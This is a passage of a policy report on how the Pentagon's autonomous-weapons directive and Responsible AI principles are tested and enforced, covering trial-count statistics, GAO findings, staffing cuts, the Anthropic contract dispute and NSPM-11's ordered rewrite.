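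The Department has since said less about its reviews. When campaigners asked about past ones in January 2023, officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. There is no public example of a later review that relied on any of DARPA's methods, but officials' silence means one could have done so without outsiders knowing.

Evidence of interest is easier to find. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) published summaries of both programmes, *CAML* (2023) and *SAIL-ON*, which suggests that officials who evaluate weapons were following the research. CAML's planned demonstrations on military platforms and SAIL-ON's military test would have let the armed forces see the methods, but a demonstration leaves out most of the work of putting a monitor into a weapon and testing the two together.

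ASIMOV is more directly connected to weapons developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate awarded COVAR's contract on DARPA's behalf, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), though this may be only an administrative arrangement. ASIMOV's teams also have to design the benchmark with help from developmental and operational testers, who should therefore at least know how to use it if it works.

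## Can the principles be tested, and has the Department followed them?

Testers can check the principles only after somebody turns them into requirements that a system can fail, such as a time limit for breaking off an attack. The Department has published a plan, a toolkit and test guidance to help, but individual programmes set most of the numerical thresholds. The Department has followed its own guidance unevenly. When GAO surveyed ten selected AI projects in 2025, four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Department's guidelines.

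### From a principle to a requirement

The plan is the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which lists 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", for carrying out the five principles. The tasks fall under six tenets that the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out a year earlier. Two of them directly concern testing. Under "warfighter trust", the Department is supposed to build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. Under "requirements validation", it is supposed to write Responsible AI into the formal requirements for AI systems.

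The Pathway makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) responsible for writing guidance and policy. The military services and defence agencies carry them out and, according to GAO, have to find the staff and money themselves. In practice, the programme office for a radar-hunting munition would have to work out what "governable" means for that munition.

The main aid for such an office is a toolkit that the CDAO released in November 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), which announced the release, called it a key deliverable of the strategy. The toolkit is voluntary, and its core is a six-step assessment that runs from setting foundations to continuous monitoring. It also links to software for carrying out the steps. Most of this software is open-source, and the CDAO offered it as a starting point without endorsing it.

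Several of the questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* concern detection and deactivation. Developers have to explain which failures they anticipate and how they will detect these and other errors. They also have to state whether they have a process for stopping the system or rolling it back, usually to an earlier version. Finally, they have to consider whether some kinds of error are worse than others, which for the munition means comparing missed alarms with false ones.

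A team can answer all of these questions without proving much. It could truthfully write that the munition has a stopping process because the operator's console has an abort button, even if nobody has tested the button under jamming. The toolkit partly guards against this, because every requirement should have a means of assessment and a benchmark for success and failure, although the team writes the benchmarks itself. If the team has not dealt with all of its concerns, it should repeat earlier stages.

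For the munition, the benchmarks might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the principle demands | Requirement for the munition | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect unintended consequences | Raise an alarm within one second for at least 95% of vehicles that resemble a radar truck but are not one | 88 alarms for 100 such vehicles |
| Avoid them | Climb away within half a second of an alarm, in at least 99% of cases | 95 climbs after 100 alarms |
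| Disengage or deactivate | With the radio link jammed, begin no new attack after the 40-minute limit | A single new attack |

Each requirement names a behaviour and a limit but not the test conditions, so a programme could pass by testing only on clear days. A complete version would list the weather, terrain and jamming in which each limit has to hold.

### What the test offices add

The binding rules for testing are in other documents. CSIAC (2025), a Department-sponsored information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, says that the Department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while its guidebooks describe how to do it.

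The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the most relevant manual, took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, as well as live-fire testing, which examines the damage weapons do and how well military equipment survives attack. The operational test office issued the manual partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09, so there are now test procedures to support the directive. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, while engineers can still change the design.

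Neither the directive nor the principles set an acceptable failure rate, and a single rate would not suit all weapons. If an electronic jammer chooses the wrong radar once in 50 attempts, its operators may lose a few minutes, but a munition with the same error rate could kill dozens of people. Each programme therefore needs its own acceptable rate. Without one, nobody can work out how many tests are enough, because that depends on the failure rate the tests are meant to rule out.

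### About 3,000 trials for one in 1,000

If the reviewers require 95% confidence that the munition will attack the wrong vehicle in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

To see why, imagine a munition that only just misses the standard, with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000. It has a 0.999 chance of getting through one trial without failing, and a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

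0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Rounded up, that is 2,995 trials. A munition with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass this test by luck at most 5% of the time. The same formula gives the number for other rates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

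If the munition fails once, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same conclusion.

The test can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A munition with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 28,000. Testers can reject fewer good weapons by allowing a few failures, but they then have to run many more trials.

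Few programmes could afford this with live munitions. At an invented price of $50,000 each, 2,995 of them would cost about $150 million, not counting targets and test ranges. Thirty successful flights would be affordable but would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Even 100 successful flights would by themselves rule out only failure rates above 3%, and 100 is the upper end of DARPA's target for physical trials in its Assured Autonomy programme. Testers can save munitions by letting each one choose a target and then ordering it to break off. They can also run thousands of simulations, but a simulated failure rate applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulation is accurate.

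The result is valid only for the conditions tested. Nearly 3,000 flights over dry ground in summer provide no direct evidence about performance in snow. Suppose the munition's defined use covers four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, each with and without jamming, for a total of 24 combinations. If testers divide 2,995 flights evenly, each combination gets about 125, enough to show a failure rate below 2.4%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 for each combination would take 71,880 flights.

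A CDAO information sheet (2022) accepted that AI systems are too complex to test under every operating condition. Testers therefore have to concentrate on the conditions they consider most likely or most dangerous. This gives an enemy an incentive to fight in the conditions that received the least testing.

The trials must also be independent. Testers who fly a munition past the same parked truck 3,000 times in one afternoon learn very little about how it handles other trucks. And when engineers retrain the image recogniser in a software update, the testers have to judge how much of the evidence from the old version still applies.

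### Testing the stop separately

A programme can reduce the number of trials if its munition has a monitor that can stop a mistaken attack. A strike on the wrong vehicle then requires two errors, a wrong choice of target and a failure by the monitor to catch it:

chance of a wrong strike = chance of a wrong choice × chance that the monitor misses a wrong choice

If the munition selects a wrong target in fewer than one in 100 attacks, and the monitor misses fewer than one in ten of those errors, wrong strikes happen in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks. Testers could show this with 368 ordinary trials in which the munition makes no errors, and 36 staged trials in which they cause an error and the monitor catches it every time. Each set of trials gives 97.5% confidence, so the combined conclusion has at least 95%. The total is 404 trials, less than a seventh of 2,995.

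The saving depends on the 36 staged mistakes resembling those that would occur in combat. The monitor may detect the error every time testers fool the munition with a crudely painted bus, but it could still miss an error involving a civilian truck that looks normal to the recogniser. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that a component's technical scores may not correlate directly with how the whole system performs in operations. The programme would therefore still need some trials of the complete munition in realistic conditions.

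Even so, the calculation is a practical argument for the governable principle, because a programme that builds a good way to detect and stop mistakes may need far less testing to show that its weapon is safe enough.

### Ten projects under review

GAO's October 2026 review gives the best public evidence of whether programmes follow the guidelines. Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, including all five of its military services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. A photo caption in Eisner's report for NPR describes three of the projects as including weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage.

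EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
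| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The answers about requirements are the most serious for testing. If a project has no requirement based on the governable principle, testers have nothing to measure the system against, so it cannot fail on that principle however badly it behaves. Some cases may have innocent explanations. An early project may not have formal requirements yet, or a requirement to abort on command may be listed under safety without anyone having connected it with Responsible AI.

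Not knowing whether anyone will monitor a system is harder to excuse, because the directive requires monitoring for any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. Three respondents were uncertain, but the totals do not show whether any of them was responsible for a weapon.

These figures cannot show how common the same problems are across the Department's projects, because GAO did not choose the ten as a representative sample and warned against generalising from them. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials told GAO the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The review covered the Responsible AI guidance, not senior reviews under the directive.

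Some respondents described practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, the Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. This is a particular problem for weapons because so much information about targets and enemy equipment is secret. The Air Force responded that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If testers cannot inspect a model, they have to rely more on trials, and it takes many trials to prove anything about rare failures.

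Programmes may also repeat one another's mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the Department does not require its staff to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing requirements.

### A council that stopped meeting

The Department created a Responsible AI Working Council in May 2021 so that its parts could solve such problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials from four parts of the Department faced problems that they thought the council could have helped solve. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, for example, struggled to get examples of good practice from others while it was building its own oversight system. GAO found that after meetings resumed, the council still had no charter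 defining its duties or how often it should meet, and might lapse again.

Few staff also support this work. The oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Department created the ten posts, which include an AI ethicist, in 2023. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks (45%) were unfinished, according to the office's own records.

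That percentage is a crude measure because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. One of the first tasks the Department completed was having its components appoint Responsible AI leads, which is far easier than building a testing framework. But four years after the Pathway came out, there are very few people to coordinate the remaining work.

The restructuring followed an August 2025 change in the CDAO's chain of command. The office now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and takes part in senior reviews. This could make it easier to write testable requirements for the principles, but it also means that one official may have to settle disputes between the people promoting AI and the people testing it.

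The Department agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but set no public date for finishing. Its record on earlier recommendations is mixed. According to GAO, the Department has carried out six of seven recommendations from a March 2022 review of its AI strategies. The seventh, to define who is responsible for what when different organisations work together on AI, remains open, and officials now expect to finish in April 2027. GAO also wants a timeline for identifying the Department's AI workforce, but the Department only partly agreed and had given GAO no new information as of September 2025. GAO has therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations.

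### Cuts to the operational test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI and autonomous systems, lost about half its staff within six months. In a May 2025 memorandum, Secretary Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it did redundant work that the law did not require, and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

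With half the staff, the director's office can examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The office approves test plans, watches the trials and reports to Congress independently of the people buying the weapon. The cut does not directly reduce the number of test flights, since the services' own test organisations run most operational trials. Some of the office's work may have duplicated the services' work, but a second opinion is useful partly because it checks the same things. AI also increases the need for this scrutiny, because somebody has to judge whether a few hundred trials covered the right conditions and which updates require new trials.

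*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025. GAO wanted the Department to update its testing policies so that troops could get new weapons sooner. Using better testing to speed up acquisition is difficult with a much smaller test office unless the new methods save a great deal of labour.

### How many weapons have had a senior review?

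The public does not know. Reportedly none had by 2022, and officials have since said that they cannot comment on specific weapons.

That explanation accounts for only part of the Department's silence. The Department could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers each year without naming a weapon. Even totals carry some risk, because an enemy who saw the first approval for fielding might conclude that a new autonomous weapon was about to enter service. Publishing the figures a few years later would reduce that risk.

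If the total were zero, it might mean that the Department had no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, that programmes had designed their weapons so that an operator still chose the target in order to avoid the review, or that they had misclassified their weapons. Programmes' records of why their weapons are exempt would help to distinguish between these explanations, but they are not public either.

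Congress may know more than outside researchers, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Department to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members can therefore ask about individual reviews in private. Outside researchers still cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

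### The Department's case for speed

The Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force and sets new timelines for development. It argues that rivals are investing heavily and that the United States will lose if it adopts the technology more slowly than they do. GAO accepts that foreign investment in military AI threatens security. The Pathway was also partly meant to speed adoption, on the theory that commanders adopt systems sooner when they trust them.

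Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the brigade's current munition hits the wrong vehicle in one of every 50 attacks, while 299 trials without a failure have shown that a new one does so less than once in 100. If the brigade makes 500 attacks a year, another year of testing means about ten wrong strikes with the old munition, when the new one would probably have caused fewer than five. In this case, requiring proof of a failure rate below one in 1,000 before replacing the old munition would do more harm than good.

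The argument is weaker if the new munition leads the brigade to attack more often. If it is cheap enough for 2,000 attacks a year, an error rate just under one in 100 could mean almost 20 wrong strikes, twice as many as before.

The Department can save some time without accepting more risk to civilians. CNAS notes that a test failure endangers human lives differently when a system has no crew aboard, and recommends adapting test safety rules to improve efficiency. According to GAO, the CDAO says it is using "sandboxes" to find gaps and risks in the rules. These are joint efforts with other agencies that compare AI projects with existing policy.

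Four of the ten respondents had no matching requirements, and the case for speed does not explain why. A team can write down in an afternoon how quickly a munition must break off an attack, and it needs that figure before it can design the test. Commanders who want to replace an old weapon early also need to know how often the old one hits the wrong vehicle under the same conditions, and finding that out takes trials or good combat records.

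## How binding are these demands, and who can change them?

The directive and the AI principles bind people inside the Department because its leaders ordered them to comply, and those leaders can rewrite or withdraw the order. Congress requires the Department to report changes and waivers, but it has left the rules on failure as internal policy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

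### Who can change what

The office of the under secretary for policy prepared the Department of Defense's 2023 text, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. A later deputy secretary could replace it in the same way. An instruction from the Department of War (2026) sets out how officials develop, coordinate, approve, publish and review such documents. Coordination lets other offices object to a change, but the instruction is itself an internal rule, which the Department reissued in January 2026.

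The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review for a single weapon without changing the directive. Suppose a brigade urgently needs the radar-hunting munition and gets a waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the munition must still stop or request operator input when it cannot keep within its limits. But senior officials do not check the design, and compliance depends on the programme office and its testers.

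Congress has passed three provisions that make it harder to keep such decisions from its members. The Congressional Research Service describes the first two in the table, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the third in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

| Provision | What the Department must report |
|---|---|
| Section 251, defence act for fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
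| Section 1066, defence act for fiscal 2025 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, every year until the end of 2029 |
| Section 1061, defence act for fiscal 2026 | Waivers under the directive; it also adds provisions on legal reviews to Section 1066 |

These duties require the Department to inform Congress but not to get its consent. For example, the Department could delete the stop-or-ask rule on 1 March and comply with Section 251 by explaining the deletion on 31 March. Notice still has some value because members who know about a change can hold hearings, withhold money or legislate.

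Members who learn of a waiver can also ask whether lawyers reviewed the weapon, because the 2023 waiver paragraph no longer expressly rules out waiving the legal review.

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and no deputy secretary can waive it. It would still apply if the Department cancelled the directive. But it has no rules as specific as the directive's on operator displays, retesting after software changes or monitoring a weapon's data, so a weapon could be lawful and still breach the directive.

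### "Any lawful use"

That difference became important on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memorandum requires suppliers to accept that the military may deploy their AI models for "any lawful use". The association also reads the memorandum as implying that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints.

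The "any lawful use" contract term removes limits that suppliers set but leaves the directive in force, so more depends on the directive. Suppose a company sells the Department a planning model on condition that a person approves every target the model picks. The Department cannot drop that condition without the company's agreement. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only limits are the law and the Department's own policy, which the Department can rewrite.

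Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy left out the AI ethics principles. It also warned that the strategy might confuse commanders because it did not explicitly rescind a long-standing preference for "meaningful human control". The directive has never used that phrase, but the warning is reasonable because officers have often misread the directive.

Open Arsenal, one of the strategy's seven new projects, could be harder to reconcile with the directive than the contract terms are. Its aim is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", which Breaking Defense suggests may mean quickly updating weapons' software and data files to counter new enemy technology. Updates that fast would conflict with the directive's rules on retesting and repeat reviews. If the enemy moved its radars onto delivery vans, engineers might retrain the munition's image recogniser overnight, but testing the new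 version could take hundreds of trials.

A companion memorandum to the strategy made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the Department's single chief technology officer, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Emil Michael, who holds that post, therefore leads the Department's push for new technology and is also one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development.

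### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep the kind of limit that the January policy was meant to remove. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks. In contract negotiations that February, the company insisted that the Department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Anthropic had also questioned the reported use of Claude to plan combat operations against Venezuela and Iran.

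Part of Anthropic's case was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. He was objecting to using the technology too early, which the directive's testing rules are also meant to prevent.

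Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. Michael said it was undemocratic for Anthropic to limit how the military used Claude. On this view, elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, within the law, and company executives should not have a veto.

Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the administration cancelled all of its federal contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. A judge granted it a preliminary injunction in March, but Michael said the ban still stood. The litigation was continuing in June.

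The two sides could agree on the facts and still hold their positions. The Department already has a procedure for deciding whether a weapon is reliable enough, and a company that trusted it would have less need for a contract term. Anthropic had grounds for caution, because no public record shows that the Department has used the procedure to approve or reject a weapon, and the Department can waive it. The studies of overconfident language models also partly support the company's position, although they did not test target selection.

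The Department's position has practical merit too. A supplier knows its model but usually knows little about the mission, and commanders cannot rely on software that its maker might withdraw because it objects to an operation. If a company withdrew a planning tool halfway through a campaign, that would count as a failure under the directive's broad definition, because the tool would have lost its intended function.

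### NSPM-11 and the order to rewrite

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policy, and allows exceptions of up to a year. Horowitz and Shanahan, former officials who had presented the 2023 directive and the 2020 principles to reporters, both told Freedberg that the memorandum reflected the Anthropic dispute, though it names no company. Shanahan thought it came too late to affect the rulings in Anthropic's lawsuits but could give the administration a "do-over" if the administration lost them.

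The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. This does not conflict with the governable principle as long as the Department has its own way to stop the system, but it could slow an urgent correction. Suppose a supplier discovers that its image recogniser mistakes school buses for radar trucks. If the supplier cannot switch off the recogniser remotely, it has to warn the Department, and the munitions could keep attacking buses until officials read the warning and reach the brigade.

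A single sentence in NSPM-11 orders the rewrite of the directive. The Secretary must issue an update within 90 days, and the Department must review the directive every year after that to keep up with AI's changing abilities. The new text must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command" and be consistent with the memorandum's policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The drafters could therefore cite the memorandum to justify either shortening the senior review or keeping all the existing clauses on failure.

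Several of the memorandum's terms resemble the 2020 principles without matching them:

| Principle or gap | Nearest idea in NSPM-11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Governable | Controllability: monitoring a system and its outcomes, and taking corrective action | Does not expressly require a way to disengage or deactivate |
| Reliable | Reliability: performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions" | The definition does not require explicit uses or lifelong testing |
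| Responsible | Accountability of commanders and heads of agencies | Mainly concerns civil liberties and other legal obligations |
| Equitable | Ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias" | Covers a different problem from unintended bias |
| Traceable | No close match | – |
| Not in the principles | Robustness: maintaining performance, even outside intended conditions | – |
| Not in the principles | Steerability: shaping a system's internal behaviour to pursue set objectives | – |

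The definition of robustness could conflict with the stop-or-ask rule. Suppose snow covers the search area, and nobody has tested the munition in snow. A designer aiming for robustness would want the munition to keep finding radar trucks, while one following the directive would want it to stop if the snow prevented it from attacking within its commander's limits. The two aims are compatible if "performance" includes recognising when to stop, but the memorandum does not define the word.

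Before June, the Department had to reissue the directive only every ten years. Annual reviews could correct mistakes sooner and keep the definitions up to date. They could also disrupt weapons programmes, because the requirements for a munition that takes five years to develop might change more than once before it reaches a brigade.

### Was the update issued?

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and showed no amendments. By early December, there was no public updated text and no public announcement that the Department had missed the deadline. There are therefore no new clauses on failure, termination or deactivation to compare with those of 2023.

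The Department may still have written a revision without publishing it. The official list includes some directives that only people with a Department certificate can open, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, which might affect weapons. Restricting access to this directive would break with practice, since the 2023 text was cleared for public release. If officials changed it on time, the defence committees in Congress should have received an explanation by early October.

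NSPM-11 orders an update without suspending the existing directive, so the 2023 text should remain in force until the Department replaces or cancels it. In a new version, small wording changes could matter as much as the number of reviewers. For example, changing "obtain" back to "seek" in the stop-or-ask rule would reopen the 2012 loophole for jammed weapons.

The Department is creating an organisation that the drafters of the 2023 directive did not have in mind. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners intend to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and aim for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress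 does not pass legislation, according to their memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The directive already applies to combatant commands, so it would cover the new command. But the 2023 text assigns the military services some of the most important duties after a weapon is fielded, such as watching for changes that call for more testing. If the command buys and maintains drones much as a service does, the new text will have to specify whether the command or the services monitor them, because otherwise each could assume the other is doing it.

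### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The Department's AI ethical principles appear to still be in force. In its October 2026 review, GAO still describes Responsible AI as the Department's approach to implementing them, and no order rescinding them has become public. The January strategy does not mention the principles, but leaving them out does not repeal them.

Paragraph 1.2.f of the directive separately applies the principles to weapons. An official who withdrew the 2020 memorandum would therefore still have to amend the directive to exempt weapons programmes from the governable principle. The directive does not apply the principles to AI tools outside weapons, such as one for repairing trucks.

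NSPM-11 could lead to changes in both places. After the new guidance comes out, the Secretary must update "all relevant policies and guidance" to match the memorandum and review them every year. The Department might replace "governable" with "controllable" in the process. Programme offices would then need to know whether "corrective action" still includes being able to shut a system down.

### What members of Congress want

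A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Several concern manipulation by an enemy. Gallego asks whether the Department has assessed whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to bases and airspace in allied countries.

An enemy could plausibly place a decoy radar beside a village in a country that hosts US forces, wait for a munition to attack it, and publicise the civilian deaths. The host government might then close its airspace to US aircraft, which could be a far greater loss to the US military than the munition. More testing against decoys would reduce this risk, and Gallego is concerned that a rushed rewrite would leave less time for it.

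The other questions cover friendly fire, safeguards for civilians, and whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. Gallego also asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on such weapons, has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. The Department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes, and a senator's letter does not oblige it to say more.

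Congress could change these demands through legislation. The Arms Control Association reported that by July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill. The Senate and House still have to agree on one text, which becomes law only if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Negotiators often drop or soften provisions during this process.

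Senate bill 4697 takes a narrower approach to one part of the problem. It defines the Department's AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, when they were the five adopted in 2020. Because the date is fixed, later edits by the Department would not change what the bill's references to the principles mean. If a bill referred only to the Department's "current" principles, officials could change its effect by issuing a memorandum.

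A fixed definition would also preserve the wording's weaknesses, such as the governable principle's lack of a time limit. The definition's effect would depend on the duties that the rest of the bill attaches to it, and the bill binds nobody unless it is enacted.

### Too slow, or a green light?

NSPM-11 prominently argues that rules like these slow down needed weapons. According to the White House, earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" that held back AI adoption, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If an enemy can field a new drone every few months, a US programme that spends a year preparing for senior review may deliver a weapon designed for a threat that has since changed.

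There is little public evidence that the senior review itself has caused such delays, since no weapon had reportedly gone through it by 2022. CSIS found that some officers wrongly believed the directive requires a human in the loop. A more likely problem is that officers with this belief reject useful designs before anyone asks for approval. Clearer guidance would fix that without removing any safeguard.

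Others read the directive almost the opposite way, as permission for developers to proceed. Advocates and experts interviewed by Breaking Defense in 2023 thought the new text had turned a vague process into a procedure that programmes could follow. It grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a full-page decision flowchart and a working group to help with reviews. But they saw no major new limits in it on developing autonomous weapons.

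That clarity is valuable to a company deciding whether to invest in an autonomous munition, since its managers can find out who has to approve the weapon and what evidence those officials want. But "green light" overstates this, because the reviewers can refuse and the 2023 text added duties on monitoring, reprogramming and geographic limits. The phrase fits best for weapons that qualify for an exemption, such as supervised defences aboard uncrewed vessels.

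Both readings can be partly right, since a procedure may take time and still encourage people to start. Without published figures on the reviews, outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

### New definitions or a new law?

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. Its main concern is the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, which the case of the scattered tank formation illustrates. CSIS goes further and wants targeting software treated as a weapon system in its own right. Bondar and Mande add that a new definition would have to come with changes to doctrine, tactics and training, and closer work with industry.

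Revising only the definitions could change more than rewriting the failure clauses. If the drafters widened "specific target group" to include any tank of a given model, a munition that an operator told to attack that model anywhere in its search area would count as semi-autonomous. It would then need no senior review, even though every clause about testing and stopping stayed the same. The change CSIS wants would instead bring more systems under review.

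Neither proposal stops a later administration from reversing the change, which is the main concern of people who want a statute. Their case is stronger after 2026, when the Department adopted a contract policy that removed suppliers' limits and the president ordered a new directive with a 90-day deadline, both within six months and without a vote in Congress. The Arms Control Association quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that politics had shifted in favour of safeguards because AI's capabilities were increasing.

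A statute also has drawbacks. Congress could take years to correct a badly drafted definition. Shanahan argued for broad principles because specific restrictions go out of date, and that argument applies more strongly to laws. The directive's retesting rules are already a poor fit for neural networks, and a law about state transition matrices would be too.

Congress could avoid some of this by legislating only the outcome. It might require a weapon to stop or get an operator's input when it cannot stay within its commander's limits, and let the Department choose the sensors, monitors and tests. Congress would still have to decide whether the Deputy Secretary could waive the requirement in an emergency and, if so, for how long.
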